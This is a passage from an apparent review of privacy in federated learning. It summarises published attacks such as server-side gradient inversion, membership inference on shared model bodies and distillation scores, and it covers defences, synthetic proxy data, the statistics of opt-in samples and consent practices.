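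The server exploits the form of the gradient for the matrix $B$, in which each of the $r$ columns is a weighted sum of the vectors for all the tokens in the text. The server changes the model's position codes so that each token has a large number in its own pair of entries of its vector, and sets up $A$ so that each column responds to one pair. One token then dominates each sum, and the server divides out the known weight to recover it. A tampered layer reveals $r$ tokens from each matrix used, so the server tampers with several layers. Their attention passes every token through unchanged so that later layers can reveal the rest.

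The attack recovered 16-token passages almost perfectly from three of the four models tested, and slightly less well from the fourth. With 64 passages in a batch, it still recovered 42% to 52% of the tokens. It also rebuilt small photos that looked close to the originals.

Sami and colleagues did not try to keep the tampered model useful, so a user who checked its accuracy would notice. They respond that phones train unattended and that one round is enough to steal the data. To carry out this attack, Ben would have to supply Ana's base model as well as receive her adapter. In a peer-to-peer group with no server, however, some participant has to choose the base model for everyone, and the others should check that it matches a trusted public copy.

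### Sharing only part of the model

The most common remedy is to keep the most personal part of a model on the user's device. Designers often describe this as private, but researchers have attacked only some of the variants:

| Remedy | Tested against an attack? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the user's own vector private | Yes, by Belal and colleagues | Weakens attacks by a server or many colluders, but not by one peer |
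| Keep the last layer private | Yes, by Abascal and colleagues, whose work follows | Attackers can still detect who took part |
| Train with dropout, or leave some layers out of the adapter | Yes, by Ran and colleagues | Weakens membership inference |
| Share one adapter and keep a second private | No; Yi and colleagues measured accuracy | Unknown |
| Replace the adapter with a short user code | No; Sui and colleagues, discussed last, measured accuracy and storage | Unknown |

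A recommender system usually has one vector for each user and one for each item. Belal and colleagues tested a design in which the user's vector never leaves the device and a penalty keeps the item vectors close to their shared values. An attacker without a user's vector can't calculate that user's scores directly. Instead, the attacker invents a user who likes everything on a list of items, trains a vector for that invented user, and combines it with the item vectors that each real user sends. This works because real users' choices also change the item vectors they send.

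In federated learning, the design lowered the server's accuracy from 57.4% to 39.4% on MovieLens, from 57.3% to 41% on Gowalla, and from 44.9% to 40.1% on Foursquare. Even the lowest accuracy, 39.4%, is more than seven times the guessing rate. With GMF, recommendation quality fell by 8.5% to 16%.

Belal and colleagues recommend the design especially for gossip learning in their abstract, but call it largely counter-productive there when discussing their results. Their results give some support to both statements. Against a single attacking user, the design changed the attack's accuracy by between −0.4 and +2.6 percentage points, so it mostly helped the attacker. Against colluding attackers who made up 20% of the users, it cut the accuracy from 45% to 16%.

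Noise gave a worse trade-off between privacy and quality in these tests. When each user added noise to their own training, federated recommendations became almost three times worse even at $\varepsilon = 100$, which guarantees almost no privacy. In gossip learning at $\varepsilon = 1{,}000$, quality was 2.4 times lower than without noise, and the attack still found 11.2% of the right users.

### Detecting a user through the shared body

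Keeping the last layer private still leaves the rest of the network, called the body, exposed. In *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning*, Abascal, Berrios and colleagues (2025) tested what an attacker can learn from the body by querying it, without any other access. The body turns each input into a list of numbers called an embedding. The attacker feeds in a few examples from one person, compares their embeddings and decides whether that person's data was used to train the body.

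A model body trained on Ana's photos tends to produce embeddings of them that are related to one another in unusual ways. One version of the attack averages the similarity of every pair of embeddings, and another measures how much the embeddings vary. Neither uses shadow models, and each decision takes about a tenth of a second.

Abascal and colleagues trained one network on photos of 256 celebrities and another on posts by 128 Stack Overflow users, giving each person a private last layer. They compared an attacker who holds some of a person's training examples with one who holds only other examples from that person. The table shows the share of participants that each attacker correctly identified at a 1% false-positive rate.

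| Data | Attacker has training examples | Attacker has other examples |
|---|---|---|
| Photos of celebrities | 61.2% | 2.9% |
| Stack Overflow posts | 98.5% | 8.2% |

The second attacker is more realistic but much weaker, perhaps partly because it received four examples per person while the first received eight. Stack Overflow users were easier to detect, probably because each writes about few subjects. The median user had posted on 12% of the topics.

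Abascal and colleagues explain the gap with a simplified model in which the body is just an average. Each of $T$ users has a personal mean, drawn with variance $\bar\sigma^2$ around a common mean, and contributes $N$ examples that vary around it with variance $\sigma^2$. All of these have $d$ dimensions. The attacker multiplies the average's deviation from the common mean by the deviation of the examples in hand. For someone who did not take part, the expected result is zero. For a participant, it is

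$$\frac{d}{T}\left(\bar\sigma^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\right) \text{ with training examples,} \qquad \frac{d}{T}\,\bar\sigma^2 \text{ with other examples.}$$

The term $\bar\sigma^2$ measures how much people differ, and it remains even if the attacker has never seen a training record. The term $\sigma^2/N$ comes from memorised examples and shrinks as each person contributes more. Random variation in the result grows only with $\sqrt{d/T}$, so the gap between participants and others, measured in standard deviations, also grows with $\sqrt{d/T}$. Ngo and colleagues' analysis of secure aggregation has the same form. Detection becomes harder with more users and easier with larger models.

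These networks were trained on data from at most 256 people, far fewer than a phone system would have, and without protective noise. Clipping alone did not stop the attack. Abascal and colleagues suggest user-level differential privacy as a defence but did not test it, so its effect on accuracy for groups this small is unknown. The formula gives good reason to expect a much weaker signal when an organisation averages over thousands of phones in each round.

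### Replacing the adapter with a short code

A newer remedy starts from the question of how much of a personal adapter is specific to its user. *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, October 2026) found that adapters trained separately for different users had much in common. In that study, 32 directions learned from one group of users captured between 54% and 68% of the changes in other users' adapters, while random directions captured less than 1%.

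A system called LINEUP learns a shared bank of 32 small adapters from one set of users. For a new user, it selects suitable adapters from the bank based on the user's history and mixes four of them for each request. It then adds a correction that depends on a code of eight numbers, which is the only part it trains for that user. The private adapters in the comparison had 4.19 million weights per user. LINEUP scored best on all twelve measures across six tasks. In one classification task, it was right 64.5% of the time, compared with 61.9% for private adapters.

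The code takes up 16 bytes, or 128 bits, which could hold at most a sentence or two of compressed text, so nobody could recover a year of messages from the code alone. But a single bit can reveal that someone probably has a certain illness, and about 33 bits are enough to give everyone on Earth a different number.

Sui and colleagues' analysis suggests that a short code discards detail and keeps habits. They measured how well corrections learned from a user's history carried over to that user's later requests. In one task, an eight-dimensional space kept 34.7% of the signal that carried over but only 12.9% of the corrections as a whole. The compression therefore keeps a larger share of what stays the same about a person, which is what an attacker looking for interests would want. All users' codes also use the same correction maps, so two codes are easy to compare.

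The system has other sources of personal information besides the code. LINEUP uses features of the user's history to choose from the bank, so whoever runs the model needs those features. The bank comes from other users' data, and someone could query it much as Abascal and colleagues queried their shared body. Sui and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that histories, codes and shared components all still need privacy safeguards.

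Researchers could test this directly with few resources. They could split each user's history in two, fit a code to each half, and measure how often an attacker can match the two codes from the same user among thousands of users. They could also give the attacker codes from a few users with a known interest and count how many others with that interest the attacker finds at a 0.1% false-positive rate. Running the same tests on full private adapters would show how much privacy the shorter codes add. If the attacker matched codes about as often as adapters, sharing codes instead would save storage but do little to hide people's habits.

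## Whether public proxy data can replace shared weights

Supporters of a fourth view argue that users should share something other than weights, because weights contain far more than other people need. A hospital that wants help with reading scans only needs to know how its partners' models would classify a scan, and the partners can tell it that without sending the models. Participants could therefore exchange predictions on public examples. *Federated Distillation on Edge Devices* (2025) claims that exchanging predictions leaks significantly less than sharing model parameters. Public or invented data could also replace users' data in some of the training and testing, which would leave less to share.

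### Sharing predictions

Distillation means training one model to imitate another model's answers. Li and Wang (2019), in *FedMD*, used it to let participants with differently designed models learn from each other. Everyone has the same public dataset, and the method works as follows:

1. Each participant trains its model on the public examples and then on its own data.
2. The server picks some public examples. Each participant runs its model on them and sends the server the model's score for every possible answer.
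3. The server averages the participants' scores for each example and sends the averages back.
4. Each participant trains its model to reproduce the averages.
5. Each participant trains briefly on its own data again, and the next round starts at step 2.

Suppose the public example is the unfinished sentence "meet me at the", and the models only choose between two words:

| Model | "clinic" | "station" |
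|---|---|---|
| Ana's | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Ben's | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Both users train their models towards the average scores, 0.4 and 0.6. Ben's model learns that "clinic" is more common than his own messages suggest, though nobody sent him a message or a weight. But he can double the average for "clinic" and subtract his own score to get Ana's score of 0.7, which gives him reason to think that she often writes about a clinic.

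Li and Wang tested the method with ten participants, each with a different image-recognition network and, in some tests, only three private images per class. Working together raised their accuracy by 20% on average, usually to a few per cent below what each model would have achieved with everyone's data. Each round used 5,000 public images, so with ten classes each participant shared 50,000 scores, far fewer than the millions of weights in many networks. Text loses this advantage because 5,000 predictions with a score for every word in a 30,000-word vocabulary require 150 million numbers. Participants would have to share fewer predictions, or only the most likely words.

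The public data also have to suit the task. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Defending against the Privacy Risk in Logit-based Federated Learning*, trained ten participants' models to read house numbers. The models reached 71% accuracy when the public images were also house numbers, and 54% when they were photos of animals and vehicles.

Some distillation methods still share weights. *Ensemble Distillation for Robust Model Fusion in Federated Learning* (Lin, Kong and colleagues, 2020) proposes FedDF, in which participants send their whole models to the server. The server runs them on unlabelled or generated examples and trains the shared model to match their average predictions. In one test, FedDF reached 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 20 rounds, while federated averaging needed 104. Lin and colleagues claim only the same level of privacy as ordinary federated learning.

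### What the server can infer from predictions

In FedMD, the server receives each participant's scores separately. Shi, Ouyang and Wang (2025), in *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation*, studied what an honest-but-curious server can learn from these scores. Their server sees only the scores, not the participants' weights or model designs, but it chooses the public examples, as servers in these schemes normally do.

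Their first attack estimates how much of a participant's data belongs to each class. A model trained mostly on cats and trucks tends to give those classes higher probabilities, even for images of other things. In their example, such a model was given photos of horses and assigned "horse" an average probability of 0.57, "cat" 0.22 and "truck" 0.07. The server therefore sends out equal numbers of examples from every class, converts the returned scores to probabilities and averages them.

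They tested this with ten participants on CIFAR-10, using FedMD and two similar schemes, DS-FL and Cronus. The estimated class shares were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, both when the classes were unevenly spread and when they were very unevenly spread. Random guesses were off by 8 and 15 points, respectively. If the classes were illnesses, the server would learn roughly what share of a clinic's patients had each one.

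The second attack is membership inference. It adapts LiRA, which compares the target model with models that did not train on a given record. The server has no data like the participant's, so it cannot train such models in the usual way. One version instead uses other participants' models, choosing those with similar class shares. The other trains 32 imitations of the participant's model on the scores that the participant sent. The imitations learn the model's general skill but do not train on its private records. If the participant's model is much more confident about a record than the imitations are, it probably trained on that record.

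In both versions, the server must already have the record and add it to the public examples. The table shows the share of training records that the imitation attack identified in the first round at a 1% false-positive rate, when classes were spread almost evenly. Random guessing would identify 1%.

| Private data | Public data | FedMD | DS-FL | Cronus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photos | More CIFAR-10 photos | 20.9% | 35.8% | 32.7% |
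| CIFAR-10 photos | CIFAR-100 photos | 11.2% | 34.6% | 28.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing images | More of the same | 3.1% | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| Purchase shopping records | More of the same | 1.9% | 5.9% | 2.4% |

At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the attack on DS-FL identified 19.4% of the CIFAR-10 records. Using a different public dataset cut this to 10.9%, so unrelated public data offers some protection against the most confident identifications. FedMD may leak less because its participants train on the public examples first, including any record the server has added.

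The high rates on photos partly reflect overfitting. Each participant had about 4,000 photos and trained on them for 20 passes before sending any scores, and a model trained alone reached only 55% accuracy on new photos. In a separate test with fewer passes, the attack identified 8.1% of records after two passes and 15.4% after six. The attack also weakened in later rounds, as the models learned from each other, then levelled off.

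Participants can refuse to send scores for public examples that are also in their own training data. The attack then has to approximate the missing scores and identifies only about 4.5% of records. But withholding scores only for these examples reveals that they are in the training data, so a participant would also need to withhold scores for other examples at random.

Adding noise during local training worked against both attacks, at a high price. These results are for DS-FL on CIFAR-10 with nearly balanced classes, using the version of the attack that relies on other participants' models:

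| Epsilon | Accuracy | Records identified at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 59.1% | 15.8% |
| Over 10,000 | 48.7% | 2.9% |
| Over 2,000 | 28.5% | 1.5% |
| 231 | 21.3% | 1.3% |

Even the lowest epsilon here is far too high to give a meaningful privacy guarantee, yet the model is already close to useless. Small amounts of noise defeat this attack, but a stronger one might still work. The noise also made the attack's estimates of class shares inaccurate. Judging by how Shi and colleagues divided the data, an attacker who assumed equal shares would have done better at every noise level.

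### How much less predictions leak than weights

Shi and colleagues conclude that federated distillation leaks less than sharing weights, but they compare results from different experiments. In earlier work on shared weights, a server identified training records with 92.1% accuracy and another participant with 76.3%. Participants attacking federated distillation have reached 67% to 75% on the same type of images. The gap for participants is small, and the studies differ in too many ways to show what caused it. Estimates of each class's share of the training data were about as good when made from predictions as the best ones made from weights.

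*From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review, reports more favourable results for defences that use distillation, which typically cut attackers' accuracy to 50–55%. However, the imitation attack was 82% accurate against DS-FL.

The clearest advantage of predictions is that nobody in these studies recovered an exact record. A server that receives gradients can sometimes do so by division, and a server that receives only predictions has nothing to divide. It can still make a likeness. Takahashi, Liu and Liu (2023), in *Breaching FedMD*, used the fact that a participant's model is more confident about people in its private photos than the server's own model is. Their server works in three steps:

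1. It trains its own model on the public photos.
2. It trains an image generator to turn a pair of predictions, one from each model, back into the public photo that produced them.
3. It gives the generator the pair it would expect for a private person, in which the participant's model is certain and its own model is not.

With ten participants using FedMD, the generated face matched the right person better than anyone else for 63.5% to 79% of 200 people, depending on the dataset. With DS-FL, whose public images have no labels, the range was 15% to 62.5%. The generated faces are typical likenesses rather than actual training photos. The public data included pictures of the same people masked, blurred or at a younger age. Takahashi and colleagues also found that gradients leak more than predictions.

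A server can also use a participant's predictions to copy its model. Wan and colleagues had a server train its own network on a participant's scores, averaged over the last few rounds with more weight on the latest. In a test on handwritten characters, the participant's model was 83.4% accurate and the copy 83.8%. With unrelated public images, both were about 54% accurate. This is less of a concern because the participants in these tests had similar data, so each model was close to the one the group was training together, which the server already has in federated averaging.

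Belal and colleagues showed that a recommender's scores for a list of clinics help identify people who visit clinics. A server would need a copy of a user's personal model to compute these scores itself, but in a recommender system that used federated distillation, users would send such scores to the server directly.

Wan and colleagues propose a defence, FedLP, in which each participant adds noise to the one class score that would most disrupt a copy's training. It lowers accuracy less than ordinary noise does for the same protection. But in the house-number test, reducing the copy's accuracy to 61% also lowered the accuracy of the participant's own model by 12 points, to about 59%, so the copy was still about as accurate as the original.

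Secure aggregation looks more promising here, because FedMD needs only the sum of the scores and all these attacks use an individual participant's scores. The sum would still leak something. If Ngo and colleagues' formula for sums of weights also holds for scores, then with 50,000 scores and a thousand other participants, two candidate contributions would be 14 standard deviations apart. That is fewer than the 63 for a million weights, but still far too many to hide which one is in the sum.

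Training on someone else's predictions can also pass on traces of their data. In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) studied language models that learned from a teacher model's word probabilities. Only the teacher saw the reference answer to each question. An attacker with the student model could still tell which records the teacher had used, with an average AUC of 0.875 across fifteen models, compared with 0.614 for the best earlier attacks. This was not federated training, and averaging many participants' predictions should weaken the traces. The attacker also needed the full record and eight comparison models.

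*Distributed Subliminal Learning* (2026) proposes exchanging outputs on random carriers instead of model updates, which might remove the need for a public dataset. The outputs would still come from models trained on private data, so the same attacks are worth trying on them.

### Proxy text written by language models

Public text is often a poor match for private text. Some proxy datasets solve this by including a small share of participants' real data, which exposes that data before distillation starts. Language models can instead generate text that resembles private messages without being given any.

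In *Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2024) made proxy data for Google's keyboard using PaLM 2-S, a Google language model that had not trained on keyboard users' typing. The model selected pages from a large web collection that people might discuss on their phones, keeping 17% of the text, and turned a fifth of the selected pages into chats. It also wrote 30 million conversations from prompts that gave an imaginary user's age and gender, the chat app, the time and the day.

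To compare the results, they trained the same small keyboard model on each dataset. In each run, more than 100,000 phones measured how often the model predicted the next word their owners typed.

| Training text | Accuracy, US | Accuracy, India |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 11.82% | 4.41% |
| Selected web text | 14.25% | 4.91% |
| Invented and converted chats | 13.08% | 4.01% |
| Selected web text and chats | 14.52% | 5.25% |

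No private data influenced this text, so it cannot leak what keyboard users typed. It could still repeat something about people whose writing was in the language model's training data.

A proxy can suit one group of users better than another. The invented chats alone helped in the US but did slightly worse than plain web text in India. Wu and colleagues suggest that the chats resemble Indian users' typing less closely than US users', and that prompts naming the country might help.

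Real data still helped a great deal. After federated training with differential privacy, the US model reached 17%. Starting from the synthetic text, it reached that figure in about 600 rounds instead of 1,100, and using fewer rounds also allows a stronger privacy guarantee. Daly and colleagues judged in 2024 that large language models could not yet match private training on users' typing. PaLM 2-S dates from 2023, so newer models may have narrowed the gap.

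Private data can also improve the proxy indirectly. Wu and colleagues scored each synthetic text with two keyboard models, one trained only on proxy text and one trained further on users' data with differential privacy. They kept the texts to which the second model gave at least as high a probability as the first, about a fifth of the total. A keyboard model trained on this smaller set reached 15.09% in the US. The filtering adds no privacy loss, because a differential privacy guarantee also covers anything later computed from the protected model without using the private data again. Developers can also ask devices whose owners have opted in to score synthetic text, which uses private data more directly.

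In *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a similar method for a feature that corrects typing errors. They used a large language model to add grammar mistakes to clean synthetic messages and simple rules to add typing slips, which produced about 1.2 million pairs of incorrect and correct sentences. They then gave each pair a weight between 0.01 and 2, with more weight for sentences to which a small model trained on users' typing assigned a higher probability than a small model trained on web text did. The model trained on users' typing had a privacy guarantee of $\varepsilon < 10$.

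The formula for the weights has three adjustable numbers, fitted to results from live tests on users. Users' private behaviour therefore shaped this dataset through both the small model and these numbers, but the reported formal guarantee covers only the small model. As a precaution, anything that looked like personal information was also removed, even if the language model had made it up.

### Whether proxy scores predict real performance

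Testing a model on public proxy data exposes nobody's test data, but it does not protect the people whose data trained the model, because the tester still needs the model or its answers. Participants can avoid sharing either by running a public test themselves and reporting only the total score.

The bigger problem is that the score may not reflect how well a model works for real users. When Google deployed earlier error-correction models, Zhang and colleagues found that scores on their existing test set did not match the results of live A/B tests, in which different users get different models and the company compares how they respond. Their own results also vary considerably with the choice of proxy data. The table gives the share of corrections that a language model judged acceptable.

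| Training data | Older test set | Synthetic test set |
|---|---|---|
| Older data only | 68.7% | 71.4% |
| Synthetic data only | 66.6% | 87.5% |
| Synthetic data, then a mixture of both | 70.5% | 85.8% |

The two tests rank the first two models in opposite order, probably because each test favours the model trained on text from the same source. At most one ranking can be right for users, and Zhang and colleagues did not report a live test of that pair.

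They did compare the first and third models live, and the third did 2.47% to 7.18% better on measures such as how often users accepted a correction. Both proxy tests had correctly favoured the third model, but the older test showed a relative gain of 2.5% and the synthetic one a gain of 20%. The sizes need not match, because user acceptance is different from quality as judged by a language model. Still, a developer who relied on the synthetic test would have expected a much bigger improvement than users' behaviour showed.

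The weights helped close this gap a little. Zhang and colleagues fitted them to live results for ten models and checked them on five others. The error in predicting live results fell by about a quarter in tests that left out one of the ten models at a time, and by about 40% on the five others. But the errors varied so much from model to model that neither improvement is conclusive.

Developers most need to know how often a proxy test ranks two models in the same order as real users would. Zhang and colleagues report prediction errors but not this rate. They could make a first estimate from their fifteen models by counting how many of the 55 pairs (45 among ten models and 10 among the other five) the proxy ranked correctly, leaving out pairs that the live tests could not separate. Until someone publishes such counts, a proxy test is a reasonable way to discard clearly bad models but a weak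 basis for choosing between two good ones.

Proxy tests are least useful for personal models, because public text can show whether a model corrects typical mistakes but not whether Ana's adapter suits the way she writes.

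## Whether opt-in samples can replace shared weights

A tester needs samples of Ana's writing to find out whether her adapter suits the way she writes, and some users are willing to provide such samples. Under the opt-in proposal, volunteers send data for a stated purpose to one accountable holder, usually the company that makes the product. The holder trains or tests models directly on the data. No volunteer's personal weights go to other users, and people who decline send nothing.

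The holder of opt-in samples can test personal models by splitting each volunteer's history by date, fitting an adapter to the earlier part and scoring it on the later part.

### Testing and training on volunteers' data

A sample that the holder uses only for testing never enters the weights, so nobody can extract it from the model. But using the sample once to choose between two finished models reveals up to one bit about all the volunteers together, and choosing among 1,000 models reveals at most about ten. A holder who keeps adjusting a model until its test score rises is in effect training on the sample, and the score will then be too high.

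A sample used for training shapes the weights, and everyone who installs the app receives them. Membership inference and prompting for memorised secrets also work on a centrally trained model. Unlike federated training, central training shows users only the final model, which leaked far less in Andrew and colleagues' audit than the whole series of shared models. The holder can also audit the model easily, because it has both the weights and the training records. But only clipping and noise put a proven limit on what the final model leaks about a volunteer.

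### How many volunteers a test needs

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and the holder wants to measure this to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. With independent examples, the standard formula gives

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{0.01^2} \approx 6{,}150.$$

Examples from one person are not independent. If the model misreads Ana's slang, it will get many of her messages wrong. The within-user correlation $\rho$ measures this dependence on a scale from 0, where a person's examples have nothing in common, to 1, where one example is as informative as all of them. With $m$ examples per user, the sample must be $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times as large as it would be with independent examples. For $m = 20$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the factor is 2.9, so the holder needs about 17,800 examples from 890 users.

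| Examples per user | Users needed | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,150 | 6,150 |
| 20 | 890 | 17,800 |
| 100 | 670 | 67,000 |
| Unlimited | 615 | Unlimited |

Asking each volunteer for 100 examples instead of 20 collects nearly four times as much private text but reduces the number of volunteers needed by only about 220, so it is better to ask more people for fewer examples each. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), for example, collected the chat histories of 300 users. At $\rho = 0.1$, the margin of error on an accuracy of 80% would be at least about 1.4 points with 300 people, however many conversations each gave.

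Comparing two models on the same examples takes fewer of them, because only the examples that exactly one model gets right affect the result. If those make up 5% of the sample, about 1,900 independent examples are enough to measure the difference in accuracy to within one percentage point. But a developer who wants a separate score for each language needs a full sample in each.

### When volunteers are not typical

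A larger sample does not reduce the second source of error, which is that users who opt in may differ from those who decline. Suppose 10% of users opt in, and the model is right 85% of the time for them but only 75% of the time for everyone else. The opt-in sample gives an estimated accuracy of 85%, but the true accuracy across all users is $0.1 \times 85 + 0.9 \times 75 = 76\%$. The error equals the share of users who decline times the gap between the groups, here $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ points. With a million volunteers, the estimate would still be 85%, with a misleadingly small margin of error of 0.07 points.

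Reweighting can correct this if the holder knows what makes volunteers different. Suppose the gap arises entirely because heavy users, whose writing the model knows better, opt in more often:

| Group | Accuracy | Share of volunteers | Share of all users | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 90% | 75% | 30% | 0.4 |
| Light users | 70% | 25% | 70% | 2.8 |

Each group's weight is its share of all users divided by its share of volunteers. Weighting changes the volunteers' average from 85% to the correct value, $0.3 \times 90 + 0.7 \times 70 = 76\%$.

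The correction makes the estimate less precise because a few light users count for a lot. By the usual approximation, these weights reduce the effective sample size to 48% of the actual size, so the holder would need about 1,850 volunteers instead of 890.

Reweighting can also fail without any sign in the volunteers' data. If the light users who declined actually get 65%, not the 70% that light volunteers get, the weighted estimate is still 76% when the true figure is about 72.6%. The holder also needs to know which group each volunteer belongs to. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) points out that WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from more than 2.6 million users, over-represents heavy users and has no demographic data. That leaves little to reweight on. And reweighting can't help a group that is missing altogether. *Attention to Non-Adopters* (2025) makes this objection to all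 chat logs, since people who rarely or never use a chatbot hardly appear in them.

### How people who consent differ

The best evidence on volunteers comes from medicine. The UK Biobank, a database for health research, invited 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69, and 5.5% joined. *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* (van Alten, Domingue and colleagues, 2024) compared the volunteers with census records for the invited population. It used ten census variables, such as age, education and home ownership, to estimate each volunteer's probability of joining, and gave more weight to those least likely to join.

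| Characteristic | People invited | Volunteers | Volunteers, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report poor health | 9.3% | 4.4% | 8.5% |
| Own their home | 73.6% | 89.9% | 75.3% |
| Have a degree or equivalent | 27.8% | 33.6% | 29.0% |
| White | 88.8% | 94.6% | 89.3% |

Volunteering even reversed the relationship between age and poor health. Older volunteers were slightly less likely than younger ones to report poor health, while older people in the census were more likely to. On average, reweighting removed 87% of the bias in such relationships when the weights used the variables under study, and about 69% when van Alten and colleagues left those variables out. The lower figure is the better guide for testing models, because no census records how well a keyboard predicts someone's words, so the weights can't use that outcome. Reweighting also cut the effective sample to 32% of its size, so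 491,268 volunteers gave about as much statistical precision as 157,000 representative people.

Evidence is mixed on whether chatbot users who donate their data resemble those who don't. For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 237 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with artificial characters, donated their chat histories. They had used the service for longer than those who declined, disclosed more about themselves and were more often single. Tests on their chats would therefore include more intimate conversation than usual. By contrast, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) found almost no difference between 425 people who donated their records from a survey site and 342 who did not. Both groups typically had about one ChatGPT conversation every four days. But all 767 were established ChatGPT users who had taken part in an earlier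 stage of the research, so the comparison covers only the last step of selection.

Measured differences between people who opt in and people who refuse can sometimes explain the unmeasured ones, and reweighting works well in those cases. In *Consent to Medical Data Processing Among Adult Primary Care Patients*, patients who refused to let researchers process their records trusted several sources of information less, but most of that difference disappeared after adjustment for vaccination status and other variables.

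The rate of consent depends heavily on the request. In *Trust by Context, Not by Design*, Wildemann and Ambach (2026) had Swiss residents ask a chatbot about upcoming votes, and 91.7% of 205 people then agreed to donate their questions for training an open-source model. The donation was simulated, the participants had typed only two or three questions for the experiment, and about half were recruited through LinkedIn, university networks and personal contacts. In a British survey, 56% agreed to a more sensitive request, linking their medical records, according to *Which demographic characteristics are associated with willingness to take part*. A company that asks for years of private messages should expect a rate closer to the Biobank's 5.5%, which leaves more room for bias.

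### Apple's comparison of synthetic and real messages

Consent does not have to mean handing over the text. In 2025 Apple described a method for learning what people's emails are about without collecting any:

1. A language model writes many synthetic messages on different topics, such as an invitation to play tennis.
2. Apple converts each one to an embedding that captures its language, topic and length, and sends the embeddings to a small number of devices whose owners have opted in to share analytics.
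3. Each device computes embeddings for a few recent emails and finds the synthetic message closest to them.
4. The device reports its choice with random noise, so that Apple learns which messages are popular overall but not what any one device chose.
5. Apple uses the popular messages to train or test models, or writes variations on them for another round.

As a simplified example, suppose there are four synthetic messages, one of them about tennis, and each device adds noise by reporting its true choice half the time and one of the four at random otherwise. If 40% of devices are closest to the tennis message, then $0.5 \times 40\% + 0.5 \times 25\% = 32.5\%$ will report it, and Apple can reverse the calculation to recover 40%. A device whose true choice is tennis reports it with probability 0.625, and any other device with probability 0.125. The ratio is 5, so $\varepsilon = \ln 5 \approx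 1.6$ for one report.

Apple gives no epsilon for the deployed system. Its older *Differential Privacy Overview* gives $\varepsilon = 4$ for data on videos that play automatically in Safari, with at most two contributions a day. If that figure applies to each contribution, the epsilons add up to as much as 8 a day and 240 a month, which is a weak guarantee for anyone who contributes regularly. The method is also subject to two kinds of bias, since the people who share analytics may not be typical and the synthetic messages only approximate their emails.

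*BLENDER* (2017) combines consent with noise in another way. Volunteers trust a central holder to add noise to their combined data, while everyone else adds noise on their own device. This lets a few volunteers contribute a lot of precision. In the earlier example of clipped updates, 1,000 users who trust the server provide as much precision as a million who add their own noise. *The Power of The Hybrid Model for Mean Estimation* (2018) notes that companies commonly have a small group of early adopters who trust them more than the average user does.

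### Recommenders in which users choose what to share

In *Towards Personalized Privacy*, Qu, Cui and colleagues (2024) let each user of a federated recommender send the server all, some or none of their history. The server maps which users visited which places and uses this to improve the shared model. The table shows, for Gowalla's location data, the share of places in each user's held-out history that appeared among the system's top 20 suggestions.

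| History that users sent | Places found |
|---|---|
| None | 14.3% |
| Under 10% | 14.6% |
| 50–60% | 15.8% |
| 90% to just under 100% | 18.1% |
| All | 18.2% |

Small contributions helped little. Sharing everything matched a conventional central system, which found 18.1%. Qu and colleagues simulated the sharing and averaged their figures over all users, so the figures don't show whether people who share get better suggestions than those who don't, which is what a company would be offering in return for sharing.

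The design is also a poor replacement for shared weights. Every user still sends item weights to the server, and Belal and colleagues showed that these help identify a user's interests even when their own vector stays private. For users who share their whole history, the server also sends their personal vectors to other people's devices.

Volunteers may later withdraw their data. Qu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning and Unlearning for Recommendation with Personalized Data Sharing*, propose FedShare, which removes withdrawn data and tries to remove its influence on the model. They simulated a population where 10% shared everything, 20% shared 30% of their history and 70% shared nothing, and then had 30% of the sharers withdraw. On film ratings, the corrected model put the right film in its top 20 suggestions 46.65% of the time, compared with 46.82% for a model retrained from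 scratch without the withdrawn data. This similarity is weak evidence of forgetting, because the model scored 47.73% before the withdrawal, only about one point more. They did not run a membership inference attack on the withdrawn records, which would be a better test.

### An opt-in programme for a code editor

Zed, a code editor, has a model that predicts a programmer's next edit. Zed trained the first version on about 500 hand-picked examples. According to Zed's *We Rebuilt Zeta from the Training Data Up*, the second version, released in March 2026, was trained on nearly 100,000 examples that users had agreed to share, and users accept its suggestions 30% more often than the first version's. Zed also gave the new model more context and a different base model, so the increase cannot all be attributed to the opt-in data.

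Zed's *How we developed Zeta2* reports that the company first had a language model reconstruct plausible sequences of edits from finished code. The results were "too clean", without the typos and second thoughts of real work. Zed kept the synthetic examples for evaluation and switched to training on data from volunteers, who supplied 250,000 to 300,000 usable requests a week. A larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, makes a prediction from each volunteer's starting point, and the small model learns to reproduce that prediction rather than what the volunteer typed next.

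Zed published the model's weights but withheld the training data, because users had agreed to let it train on their data but not publish it. Anyone can therefore run membership inference on the weights. The harm is limited because Zed collects data only from open-source projects, whose code is public. But the data includes edits that programmers have not yet published, which may contain things they later delete.

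### Pressure to consent

Critics object that consent often isn't freely given. *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) reports that most major chatbots train on consumers' conversations by default. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced the same default for individual users of its Copilot coding assistant, who can opt out. JetBrains' *Detailed data sharing for better AI* (2025) describes data sharing that is on by default for people with free, non-commercial licences. JetBrains also offers free subscriptions to some companies that take part.

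The opt-in choice can also be too crude. Data Leverage's *The Coding Agent Data Deal* (2026) objects that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, can only refuse, and have their data kept for 30 days, or allow any research use for five years.

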